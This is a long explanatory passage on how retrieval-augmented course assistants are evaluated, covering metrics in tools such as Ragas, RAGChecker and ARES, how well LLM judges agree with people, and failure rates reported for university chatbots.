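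Evaluation scores can depend on the version of the tool. In the documentation for Haystack 2.30, *ContextRelevanceEvaluator* scores a question's context by the share of its statements that are relevant. In the documentation for version 3.5, the score is 1 if the judge finds at least one relevant statement and 0 otherwise. If the context is a syllabus chunk whose 40 sentences count as 40 statements, and one is relevant, the score rises from 0.025 to 1 with no change to the search. The default judge also changed, from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-5.6-terra. A team that upgrades mid-term should rerun its old tests before comparing scores.

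Definitions of "context precision" vary even more. In RAGChecker, it is the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant. In Ragas, according to Langfuse's *Evaluation of RAG with Ragas*, it measures whether the relevant chunks are ranked near the top. DeepEval, an evaluation tool that both frameworks can connect to, has a "contextual precision" metric, which Haystack's *DeepEvalEvaluator* describes as grading whether the answer contains irrelevant extra information. The same page describes DeepEval's faithfulness metric as grading how factual the answer is. But that metric receives only the question, the context and the answer, so it can measure at most whether the context supports the answer.

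### What Ragas and TruLens add

For LlamaIndex users, the main addition in Ragas is a faithfulness score that counts claims. Ragas can also use HHEM-2.1-Open, a small free classifier from Vectara, for the second step, checking each claim. This helps a course that wants to check all its live answers without paying for a large model on every claim.

Ragas also evaluates retrieval in more detail than the relevance evaluators in either framework. Besides context precision, it measures context recall, which DataStax's *Evaluate RAG Performance* describes as the retriever's ability to find all the information the answer needs. A relevance score can't detect missing information, because if the answer needs both the late-work rule and the calendar and the search returns only the rule, everything it returned is still relevant.

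TruLens adds less because LlamaIndex already has evaluators for all three parts of the TruLens triad, and Haystack lacks only one for answer relevance. However, TruLens scores each retrieved chunk separately and looks for evidence for each claim, while LlamaIndex judges the answer as a whole. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* explains that the TruEra team designed the triad for companies with few reference answers. Most courses also have few reference answers.

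### RAGChecker

RAGChecker gives the most detailed account of an answer, but it needs a complete reference answer for every question. A model splits the reference answer and the assistant's answer into claims, and a second step checks which claims each answer and each retrieved chunk support. A chunk counts as relevant if it contains a claim from the reference answer, so nobody has to mark chunks, and the same test set can be used when the chunk size changes.

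Suppose a student asks what happens to late homework. The reference answer makes five claims: the penalty is 5% a day, weekends count, a doctor's note cancels the penalty, the note is due within seven days, and the teacher accepts nothing after ten days. The retriever returns a slide with the deadline and a chunk of the 2025 syllabus, which gives the old 10% penalty but the same rules on weekends and doctor's notes. The assistant makes four claims: the penalty is 10% a day, a doctor's note cancels it, the teacher accepts nothing after ten days, and students can't submit by email.

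| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Claims in the answer that match the reference | 2 of 4 |
| Recall | Claims in the reference that the answer covers | 2 of 5 |
| Claim recall | Claims in the reference that the chunks contain | 3 of 5 |
| Context precision | Chunks that contain a claim from the reference | 1 of 2 |
| Context utilization | Reference claims in the chunks that the answer covers | 1 of 3 |
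| Faithfulness | Claims in the answer that the chunks support | 2 of 4 |
| Noise sensitivity | Wrong claims that come from a chunk (10%) | 1 of 4 |
| Hallucination | Wrong claims that are in no chunk (email) | 1 of 4 |
| Self-knowledge | Right claims that are in no chunk (ten days) | 1 of 4 |

Precision and recall combine into an overall score, F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.44. The wrong penalty counts as noise sensitivity, which suggests a problem in the documents, while the invented email rule counts as hallucination, which suggests a problem in the generator. Neither framework's own evaluators make this distinction. RAGChecker also separates wrong claims by whether they come from relevant or irrelevant chunks. The 2025 syllabus counts as relevant here because part of it is still right.

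Ru and colleagues used RAGChecker to test eight pipelines on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. In the best pipeline, which used GPT-4, the retrieved text supported 92.9% of the claims in the answers, but only 62.0% of the claims matched the reference answers. Of all claims, 28.9% came from relevant chunks but did not match the reference, 3.5% came from irrelevant chunks and did not match, and 5.7% were hallucinated. The gap between support and matching probably overstates how often a faithful answer is wrong, because RAGChecker counts any claim missing from the reference as incorrect, even if it is true. Teachers who use it will need full reference answers, or helpful extra details will lower the score.

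LlamaIndex users can run RAGChecker on their own output. LlamaIndex's *RAGChecker* includes a short program that converts an answer and its retrieved chunks into the format RAGChecker needs and adds the reference answer.

### ARES

ARES uses the same three criteria as TruLens but also estimates its own uncertainty. It trains three small models as judges on the course's or company's own documents, rather than using a large general model. Each judge answers yes or no for one criterion. A language model writes questions and answers from the documents as good examples. For bad examples, ARES pairs questions with the wrong passages or answers, and has the model write answers that contradict the passage.

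The team also has people label about 150 real cases, which ARES uses to correct the judges by a method called prediction-powered inference. For a simple average, the method works like this:

corrected score = judge's average on all cases + (people's average − judge's average on the labelled cases)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 1,000 unlabelled answers for faithfulness. On the 150 labelled answers, it passes 132 (88%), while people pass 123 (82%). The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected score is 90 − 6 = 84%. If the judge's only errors were nine answers it wrongly passed, the margin of error is about 4 points, compared with about 6 points using the 150 human labels alone. The unlabelled answers reduce the margin more when the judge agrees with people more often.

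Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that ARES needs 78% fewer human labels than an evaluation based on labels alone. This would help a university compare several assistants. For a single course, training three judges is probably more work than it is worth, but the correction needs only a spreadsheet. A teacher could label 150 answers scored by any pass/fail judge and use the same formula to correct the judge's average.

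## Can the automatic judges be trusted, and can they find the stage at fault?

A course team can't read thousands of answers, so it uses a language model to identify the wrong ones and, ideally, the pipeline stage that caused each error. Models do both jobs well enough to be useful on average, but they make many mistakes on individual answers.

### The first list of failures

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) was the first catalogue of failures in these pipelines. It draws on three systems: a tool that helps PhD students review research papers, one tested on 4,017 biomedical papers, and the AI Tutor, a course assistant at Deakin University in Australia. The AI Tutor answered questions using a unit's PDFs, web pages and transcribed videos, and a pilot with 200 students began in October 2023.

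The table lists their seven failure points, with examples from the invented statistics course.

| Failure point | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing content | No document mentions calculators in the exam, but the assistant answers anyway |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The late-work rule ranks third and the top-k is 2 |
| Not in context | The search finds the rule, but a later step that trims the results leaves it out |
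| Not extracted | The rule reaches the model, which overlooks it among other text |
| Wrong format | A student asks for a table and gets a paragraph |
| Incorrect specificity | A student asks how to compute a variance and gets only the number |
| Incomplete | A student asks for the main points of three lectures and gets those of two |

The paper doesn't estimate how common each failure is. It includes examples only from the biomedical test, because the other two systems are confidential, so readers can't see what went wrong for the students at Deakin. Bad splitting isn't listed as a separate failure, although the paper discusses it as a cause of poor retrieval.

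For the biomedical test, Barnett and colleagues asked 1,000 questions and had OpenAI's evaluation software mark the answers. They checked by hand every answer the software marked wrong, along with 40 others, and found the software "more pessimistic than a human rater". They add that the human reviewers weren't biomedical experts, so the software may sometimes have been right. A teacher who checks an automatic judge's marks on their own course does know the subject.

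*RAGExplorer* (2026) turns the list into a program that gives each wrong answer one failure point. It checks for unanswerable questions first, then for format, then for retrieval, and attributes whatever remains to the generator. Retrieval passes if the search found at least 70% of the evidence, a threshold chosen because systems often answer correctly with only part of it. This threshold affects which stage an error is attributed to. If the search finds three of the four chunks a question needs, the program attributes the error to the generator, even if the missing chunk caused it.

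### Sixteen types of error

Leung and colleagues extended the catalogue to 16 types and tested how well a program could assign errors to them. Their pipeline split documents into 128-token chunks with a 25-token overlap, retrieved the eight nearest to each question, kept the five that a reranker ranked highest, and passed these to Llama 3 8B. They ran it on 3,108 English questions from DragonBall, an artificial collection of company reports, court judgments and hospital records. GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers and marked 73.3% correct and 832 wrong.

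The table gives the program's count for each type, before and after they improved the pipeline.

| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Chunks are too small to make sense alone | 0 | 0 |
| | Underchunking | Chunks mix several topics | 32 | 10 |
| | Context mismatch | A cut separates a text from what explains it | 207 | 78 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The search doesn't return the relevant chunks | 229 | 122 |
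| | Low relevance | The chunks are only loosely related to the question | 33 | 8 |
| | Semantic drift | The chunks match the keywords but not the intent | 0 | 0 |
| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a chunk that the answer needs | 53 | 28 |
| | Low precision | The reranker puts irrelevant chunks near the top | 6 | 0 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model answers when it should decline | 6 | 5 |
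| | Fabricated content | The model adds information found in no chunk | 34 | 53 |
| | Parametric overreliance | The model answers from memory | 4 | 0 |
| | Incomplete answer | The answer omits important details | 17 | 26 |
| | Misinterpretation | The model misstates a chunk | 178 | 164 |
| | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but doesn't address the question | 14 | 8 |
| | Chronological inconsistency | The model confuses dates or their order | 3 | 13 |
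| | Numerical error | The model gets a figure or calculation wrong | 16 | 19 |

Before the improvements, the program attributed 32.7% of the errors to generation, 31.5% to retrieval, 28.7% to chunking and 7.1% to reranking. (The paper prints 29.7% for chunking, but its counts give 28.7%.) Fabricated content made up only 4% of the errors, although people worry about it most.

The program works backwards from the generator:

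1. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the chunks of the right document and picks those that the answer needs. It does this ten times, and the program keeps the chunks it picked more than eight times.
2. If more than half of these chunks reached the generator, the program attributes the error to generation. It does the same if there are no such chunks, because the question is then probably unanswerable.
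3. Otherwise, if the retriever found a needed chunk and the reranker dropped it, the program attributes the error to reranking.
4. Otherwise, the model lists the concepts in the question and looks for them in the needed chunks. If the chunks contain fewer than 80% of the concepts, the program attributes the error to chunking, and if not, to retrieval.

The model then picks an error type within that stage, again ten times, and the program takes the most frequent choice.

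To check the program, Leung and colleagues labelled 406 of the 832 answers themselves. They confirmed 377 as errors, so GPT-4o had marked 29 acceptable answers as wrong, about 7% of the 406. For each confirmed error, they chose the earliest stage that had gone wrong. The table compares their choices with the program's.

| Stage chosen by people | Program: chunking | Program: retrieval | Program: reranking | Program: generation | Total |
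|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |

They agreed on the stage for 218 errors, or 57.8%. Two labellers who chose at random in these proportions would agree on about 28.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore

(0.578 − 0.283) / (1 − 0.283) = 0.41

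where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the error type, the program agreed with people in 40.3% of cases.

Simpler designs did worse. When GPT-4o-mini received all the information at once and had to choose one of the 16 error types, it agreed with people on the stage at fault in 41.1% of cases. When it went through the stages in order, starting with chunking, it agreed with them in 47.5% of cases but never identified a chunking error correctly.

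### How far to trust the shares

The 57.8% agreement is more of a problem because the program's mistakes lean towards generation. People attributed 161 errors to retrieval and 93 to generation, while the program attributed 127 to retrieval and 122 to generation. In the most common disagreement, with 40 cases, people attributed the error to retrieval and the program attributed it to generation. The program's second step probably explains many of these cases. If a question needs three chunks and the search returns only two, the program attributes the error to generation, whereas a person looking for the earliest fault would attribute it to retrieval.

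The hand labels make it possible to adjust the shares. Of the errors that the program attributed to generation, for example, people attributed 40 of 122 to retrieval, so about a third of the program's 272 generation errors probably belong there. Doing this for all four stages gives the number of retrieval errors as

239 × 24/83 + 262 × 85/127 + 59 × 12/45 + 272 × 40/122 ≈ 349

which is 42% of 832.

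| Stage | Program's share | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | 42.0% |
| Reranking | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Generation | 32.7% | 24.1% |

The program attributed the most errors to generation, but after the adjustment retrieval accounts for the most, by a wide margin. The adjusted figures are also rough, because they assume that the labelled errors are typical. The labelled sample was apparently not random, since it contains 45 of the 59 errors that the program attributed to reranking. It seems safe to conclude that retrieval caused more errors than reranking in this pipeline, but it is unclear whether chunking or generation caused more.

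The 4% for fabricated content is even less certain, because it depends on the error type, on which agreement was only 40.3%. The model chose the same type at least nine times out of ten for 541 of the 832 errors, but it could be repeating the same mistake.

The share of errors attributed to each stage also changes with the documents. On CLAPnq, a set of real questions about Wikipedia articles, the program attributed 76.4% of 1,222 errors to generation. It attributed none to chunking because the passages came ready-made. On the Chinese version of DragonBall, reranking was the largest category, with 31.1% of 1,284 errors. A course team can't assume that any of these distributions applies to its own assistant.

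Even so, the rough diagnosis led to a better pipeline. Leung and colleagues switched to a splitter that cuts between sentences and passed more chunks to the generator, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. That gain doesn't depend on the stage labels, since GPT-4o marked the answers the same way both times. They made the changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one helped. The human labels would have supported the same changes, since people attributed 63% of the errors to chunking or retrieval.

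### Finding the fault without a reference answer

Leung's program needs a reference answer for every question, so it can't diagnose failures on live questions from students. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGLog, a tool that needs only the pipeline's logs. It reads the calls to the language model, the embedding model and the database, works out which stage each call belongs to, and checks every stage separately with rules, similarity scores and a small language model.

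Their parental leave example shows why the log is useful. An employee asks how many days of leave new staff get, and the assistant replies that the documents don't give a number. The log shows that the right passage reached the generator, which did not use it. Without the log, a developer would probably suspect the search.

Naveed and colleagues tested RAGLog on 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines. In 37% of the runs, at least one stage was faulty, but more than a third of these runs still produced a correct answer. For example, a retriever may miss the definition of GDPR, the European data protection law, but the model supplies it from memory. The same fault would do harm if the question were about a company's own rules. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs with a fault before the generator. This is close to the 75% in Leung's hand labels, although RAGLog doesn't count chunking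 as a stage.

On natural faults, RAGLog found the faulty stage with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for Claude Code and 0.52 for Codex, two general coding agents given the same logs. An analysis takes about five seconds and costs half a cent, so a course could check every answer.

RAGLog covers only what happens after a student asks a question, so it would probably not flag an answer based on a scrambled table or the 2025 syllabus.

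Faults are harder to locate when an agent searches several times, because a later search can hide or repair an earlier mistake. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a fault at a known step of such runs, let the agent continue, and tested whether several methods could identify that step. One method located 91% of the faults planted at the first step but none at the second or third. Its answer was the first step in 96% of all cases, so the 91% is weak evidence that it can locate faults. An LLM judge and a method based on repairing steps located only 25% to 48% of the faults at the later steps.

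### Do judges and people agree about grounding?

Judging whether a passage supports a sentence should be easier than tracing an error to the stage that caused it. The most detailed comparison of automatic and human judges comes from TREC, a yearly series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained NIST assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both judged whether the cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all.

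The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same level of support for 56% of 6,742 sentences. Chance alone would give about 34%, so kappa is roughly 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support for 18% of the sentences, compared with 35% for the assessors. On another 4,165 sentences, the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise probably came from assessors going along with the label.

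The assessors also made mistakes. Another person re-judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch and, among those from the first set of sentences, agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the NIST assessor in 31%. Some assessors had overlooked support in the middle of a passage or apparently relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o had confused similar terms and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. For example, a course assistant might write, "You lose 5% a day, up to a maximum of 30%." If the syllabus sets no maximum, a judge that ignores the end of the sentence could miss the invented part.

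GPT-4o did much better at ranking the 45 systems. Its ranking correlated with the assessors' at above 0.79 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found the same pattern with the open model gpt-oss-120b, whose scores ranked systems much as people did but varied more on single questions. A judge that is equally lenient to every system can still put them in the right order. A course team can therefore trust a judge more to compare two chunk sizes than to decide whether one student received a grounded answer. The comparison is less safe if the change also affects the style of the answers. For example, a judge that is lenient about partly supported sentences will favour a version that writes more of them.

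Judging whether a passage is relevant to a question seems harder. In the 2025 track, the best automatic entries matched the human grade on a five-level scale for 30% to 34% of the passages. Some of the mismatches were probably only one level apart.

Newer judges agree with people at close to the rate that people agree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models judged whether sources supported claims. They agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of a small shared sample. Most of GPT-5.2's disagreement came from 12 claims that it rejected and an annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. In *FACTUM* (2026), the open model Llama 3.1 70B had an average kappa of 0.68 with human assessors, compared with 0.71 between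 the assessors themselves.

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with people on 86.7% of decisions but had a kappa of only 0.50, because most decisions were of the same kind. If 90% of a course assistant's answers are grounded, a judge that marks every answer as grounded agrees with the teacher 90% of the time and never finds an error.

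Small error rates also add up over a long answer. *Averaging Bias* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B disagreed with an annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences in summaries, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. If the disagreements are independent, a five-sentence answer judged by Qwen has a 41% to 54% chance of containing at least one disagreement. This is a reason to read a failed answer before counting it as an error.

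### Numbers, negation and examples

Some errors are harder for automatic metrics to detect than others. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry built 500 test cases in 2026 by changing answers in controlled ways, such as rewording them, altering a number or adding a "not". They measured how well each metric separated harmless changes from harmful ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

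| Metric | Changed numbers | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.854 | 0.542 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.111 | Not among the figures they discuss |
| LLM judge of meaning | Not among the figures they discuss | 0.695 |

A faithfulness check would therefore probably catch the assistant changing the late penalty from 5% to 10%, but it might miss a missing "not" in "the teacher does not accept late projects". On numbers, comparing embeddings did worse than guessing.

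Shapiro and Lindemann tried a small support classifier for CourseChat, their tutor for business students. The classifier labels a statement as supported, contradicted or neutral relative to a source passage. They wanted it to block answers that contradicted their source, and tested it on two such errors that the live system had made. It missed both at the threshold they proposed, although it caught simplified versions of some errors. Two cases are too few to estimate a miss rate.

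The classifier also labelled a legitimate teaching example as neutral, because the example used hypothetical figures that weren't in the source. Statistics tutors often write such examples. If a student asks for an illustration of the paired t-test and the tutor makes up scores for six people, no passage will support those scores, and a filter that blocks all unsupported content would block the illustration. A builder could have the tutor mark invented figures as examples and set the judge to skip them, while still checking the explanation around them.

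### When a model writes the test

Teams often test their judges on artificial errors, which are easy to produce and come correctly labelled, but are also much easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on labelled examples. The detectors' F1 score was 99.6% on HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers that a model was instructed to write, but only 66% to 69% on benchmarks of errors that models had made unprompted. RAGLog and the coding agents also scored higher on planted faults than on natural ones, and the gap was largest for the agents. Codex scored 0.52 on natural faults and 0.82 on planted ones. ARES trains its judges partly on answers that deliberately contradict their passage, so its sample of human labels matters a lot.

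Generated questions can distort the diagnosis in a similar way. They tend to reuse the chunk's terms, so the search finds it easily and most errors in the test come from the generator. The team may then spend its time on prompts while students' vaguer questions fail in the search. Barnett and colleagues concluded from their three systems that validation is only feasible once a system is in use, because nobody knows beforehand what people will ask. That is a little strong, since old forum questions give a fair idea, but it is a good reason to repeat the diagnosis on real logs after a few weeks.

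Another risk of using one model to write the reference answers and a second to do the judging is that models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both would probably choose the textbook's formula for the sample variance over the teacher's. In the TREC disagreements, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more often than the independent person did (a kappa of 0.60 against 0.29 on the first set). Agreement from a second model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a second person.

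### Calibrating a judge

A team can test its judge against answers it has labelled by hand. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), for example, the researchers labelled 540 items for faithfulness without seeing the judge's scores or which model had written the text. They adjusted the judge's prompt until its verdicts came closer to their labels, then tested it on 108 further items they had set aside. With the final prompt, they compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that Kimi offered the best balance of agreement and cost. Kimi and DeepSeek also rated fluency, and both were stricter than people by an amount that depended on the language, so a course taught in Finnish shouldn't rely on a calibration done in English.

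A course team can label fewer answers if it chooses them well. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers for grounding, passes 900 and fails 100. A random sample of 100 answers would include only about ten that the judge failed, so the staff instead label 50 from each group, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| Judge's verdict | Answers | Labelled by staff | Ungrounded in the sample | Estimate for the whole group |
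|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 900 | 50 | 3 | 54 |
| Failed | 100 | 50 | 35 | 70 |

An estimated 124 answers, or 12.4%, are ungrounded, while the judge reported 10%. The judge caught 70 of the 124, or 56%. Yet it would agree with the staff on about 92% of all 1,000 answers, since 846 of the answers it passed are grounded and 70 of those it failed are not. The simple correction formula in ARES would give a wrong estimate here because it assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample, whereas the staff labelled equal samples from unequal groups. They have to scale each group up separately, as in the table.

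The 3 in 50 is the weak point, because with so few cases the true number of ungrounded answers among the 900 could be anywhere from about 11 to 149 (95% confidence interval). Labelling another 150 of the passed answers, which nobody would otherwise read, would narrow this range considerably, while labelling more of the failed answers would change the total very little.

Staff can keep the labelled sample and rerun the judge on it whenever they change the judge's model or prompt. If they also label the likely cause of each error, starting with whether the right passage reached the generator, a few dozen real errors should be enough to show whether to fix the search or the generator first.

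## How often do course assistants fail in practice?

The share of bad answers in published studies ranges from 6% to more than half. The studies tested different assistants, but they also measured different things and used different people or programs to mark the answers.

Teaching staff rated answers in two of the studies. *Towards Reliable Agents* (Wang, Harjono and Lawrence, 2025) describes an assistant that ran for two years in a computer science course at the University of British Columbia, where teaching assistants rated its replies to students. In *GPT-only vs. GPT with RAG* (Cakar, 2026), three programme directors at DHBW Heidenheim, a German university, rated some answers about its degree programmes. *Generative AI-Based Virtual Assistant Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Verşebeniuc, Elands and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students at Maastricht University got questions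 about project rules right with an assistant's help.

Language models did most of the marking in three other studies. Bilgin and colleagues used Ragas to score the chatbot that answers from Bursa Technical University's regulations. Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026), in *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, used it to score an assistant inside Moodle, a learning platform. Wang and Lawrence (2025), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared several models on questions from four computing courses.

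The last two studies depend mainly on students' reports. *RAGent* (Vetluzhskikh and Alam) describes an assistant for a data science course at the University of Maryland, and *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (Gray and Hobbs, 2026) describes Beacon, which supports programming modules at Bath Spa University.

| Study | Corpus | Generator | Test | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One computer science course | GPT-4, later GPT-4o-mini | 451 student questions in 2024 | Teaching assistants | 67% of valid questions got a helpful answer, 6% of all got a wrong or harmful one |
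| Cakar | Two flyers, one module handbook | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90 questions | Word overlap; three directors for 30 questions | Overlap score of 0.60–0.68 on one flyer, 0.88–0.97 on the handbook |
| Verşebeniuc and colleagues | Project rules | GPT-3.5 | 8 scenarios, 64 students | Answer key | 44% correct with the assistant, 36% without |
| Bilgin and colleagues | 97 PDFs of regulations | GPT-4o-mini | 5 runs of 20–73 questions | Ragas | Faithfulness of 0.15–0.33 |
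| Ostrowska and colleagues | Course files | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Number of questions not stated | Ragas | Faithfulness of up to 0.98 |
| Wang and Lawrence | Four computing courses | Several | 241 questions | Ragas | Correctness of 0.54–0.59 |
| Vetluzhskikh and Alam | One data science course | GPT-4o | Sessions with 125 students | Feedback forms | 1.9 wrong answers per session |
| Gray and Hobbs | Programming modules | gpt-oss-120b | 6 tasks, 15 students | Students' opinions | 93% agreed that answers matched the module |

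### Two years in a computer science course

The British Columbia study comes closest to a real failure rate, because students asked the questions for their own purposes.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 75 | 451 |
| Invalid questions, which nobody could answer | 21.5% | 13.5% |
| Helpful answers, among valid questions | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Wrong or harmful answers | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| Questions that needed context from the documents | 72.2% | 86.3% |

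The 2023 percentages fit 79 questions better than the stated 75. In 2024, about 129 of the 390 valid questions got an unhelpful answer, but only 28 answers in all were wrong or harmful. Most failures therefore left students without help, which is annoying but much less dangerous than misinforming them.

Between the two years, the developers switched to a smaller model, wrote prompts that discourage answers that only look helpful, and handled different types of question differently. They also stored earlier answers and reused one whenever a new question was at least 95% similar to an old one, which happened for 21% of the questions in 2024. It isn't clear which change helped. Reuse is also risky when questions differ in a single detail, since a question about exercise 7.12 could easily be 95% similar to one about exercise 7.13.

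Wang and colleagues conclude that missing documents, not retrieval, are the main problem in a small corpus. Part of their evidence is a separate benchmark of questions written from seven textbooks, so the corpus always contained the answer. Their own simple pipeline scored 0.556 for correctness on this benchmark, and OpenAI's Assistants API, which they describe as using more advanced retrieval, scored 0.557. In the live course, however, the assistant often lacked relevant text and wrote plausible but potentially misleading answers.

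This is believable, but the study doesn't count how often a document was missing and how often the search overlooked one. The 86.3% in the table is probably the share of questions that depend on course material. It can't be the share with missing documents, because the teaching assistants found two-thirds of the answers helpful. The two causes are also easy to confuse without checking the corpus. When CourseChat's developers rechecked 24 topics for which their tutor had found nothing, the corpus contained material on 19 of them.

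Wang and Lawrence, who looked at individual test cases, provide better support. Retrieval improved scores only slightly in the advanced database course, where they had expected it to help most. They found that the uploaded materials often didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without documents, answers to questions that depended on course-specific information averaged 0.32 for correctness. Adding documents helped, but these answers still scored below answers to general questions, which the models could often answer from memory.

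They advise uploading the syllabus and the answers to common questions first. To test stored answers, they added the reference answers to the database and asked reworded versions of the same questions. The assistant did very well, as expected when the right answer is in the database, but real students would also ask questions that no teacher had answered yet.

### When students act on the answers

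The Maastricht study is unusual because it measured what students believed after using the assistant. Each participant read eight short cases about project rules. In one, a student misses the final examination because his bus leaves early, and the participant has to choose what happens to his grade. Every question included the option "I don't know". One group used the assistant for the first four cases and the other for the last four.

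Verşebeniuc and colleagues emphasise that students with the assistant gave more correct answers in five of the eight cases and chose "I don't know" less often. The remaining answers were wrong, so their share follows from the other two. Averaged over the eight cases:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.1% | 43.5% |
| "I don't know" | 30.8% | 13.9% |
| Wrong | 33.1% | 42.6% |

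The assistant made students more willing to commit to an answer, and slightly more of the added answers were wrong than right. A student who doesn't know the rule will probably ask the coordinator, but one who is confidently wrong may not, so the assistant could easily do more harm than good.

The most worrying result came in the fifth case, where the share of correct answers fell from 53.3% without the assistant to 35.3% with it, and wrong answers rose from 16.7% to 61.8%. Yet 44% of the students gave the assistant the top score for helpfulness in this case, more than in any other. According to the researchers, the assistant had trouble telling a project meeting from an exam because the reference document lacked the necessary information. Correct answers also fell in the seventh case, which concerned a situation the rules didn't cover.

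The improvement in correct answers is statistically significant only with these two cases excluded. Excluding them seems hard to justify when measuring performance, since assistants ordinarily face incomplete documents and situations the documents don't cover. On the other hand, some students may have misread a correct reply, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model at the time of the test in June 2024. Its Ragas faithfulness score was only 43%, so a newer model might well do better.

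### Faithfulness scores of 0.19 and 0.97

The Bursa chatbot had an average Ragas faithfulness score of 0.19 over five runs, although its search seemed nearly perfect (context recall reached 0.97). The Moodle assistant's faithfulness score was 0.97 on science and technology subjects and 0.98 on the humanities. Neither system's scores are safe to take literally, but a literal reading would be that about four-fifths of the Bursa chatbot's claims had no support in the retrieved text and almost all of the Moodle assistant's claims had some.

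Bilgin and colleagues suggest three reasons for their low score. Ragas penalises every detail the model adds from memory, even a correct one. The regulations are in Turkish, while Ragas works mainly in English. And the model is prompted for full answers, which contain more claims.

In a second check, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether the passages supported every claim in an answer, and apparently 50% to 65% of the answers passed, depending on the run. They report this as "answer correctness", but it measures grounding. If half the answers were fully supported, the average faithfulness would have to be at least 0.5, so at least one of the two judges must have been badly wrong.

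Another possibility is that the generator never received the retrieved text. The cost figures count only 20 to 32 input tokens per question, far too few to include three articles of regulations. These figures may cover only the student's question. But if the generator received nothing else, it was answering from its training alone, and a very low score would be correct.

Bilgin and colleagues found three recurring faults in the unsupported answers. The model drew procedural conclusions that the article didn't state, supplied plausible dates when the documents' own dates were unclear, and merged conditions from two articles into one rule. These examples are probably more useful than the average to someone building an assistant.

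The Moodle score of 0.97, by contrast, comes from the best combination of chunk size, model and temperature (a setting that controls how varied the wording is) that Ostrowska and colleagues tried for science subjects. They don't mention a separate set of questions for a final check, so the score may partly reflect tuning to the test questions. Among the three modes students can choose from, the highest faithfulness was 0.92, for short factual answers.

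Cakar's study shows that automatic scores and human ratings can rank systems differently. She compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without the university's documents. On easy questions about one flyer, the model without documents scored higher on word overlap, by 0.72 to 0.68. The three directors, who didn't know which system had written which answer, rated the model with documents higher, by 0.71 to 0.45. They explained in their comments that the model without documents gave plausible but generic answers.

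Generic answers score well on word overlap because they share many words with the reference. The model without documents scored 0.52 to 0.62 on questions about a module handbook it had never received, so a score of about 0.6 may mean little more than a well-phrased guess. With the documents, scores on these questions rose to between 0.88 and 0.97. The directors rated only answers about the flyer, so nobody checked by hand whether the handbook answers were as good as their scores suggested.

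### What small tests can establish

Many of these tests are small, and a percentage from a small test can be far from the true rate. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If an assistant succeeds on a share *p* of *n* questions, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The assistant in the Madrid vocational course declined seven of eight questions that its documents didn't answer. With p = 0.875 and n = 8, the interval is

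(0.875 + 0.240 ± 0.332) / 1.480 = 0.53 to 0.98

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), isn't suitable for samples this small because it would give an impossible range of 65% to 110%.

| Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid: 7 of 8 unanswerable questions declined | 88% | 53–98% |
| Madrid: 13 of 16 answerable questions fully right | 81% | 57–93% |
| A test with 22 of 25 answers right | 88% | 70–96% |
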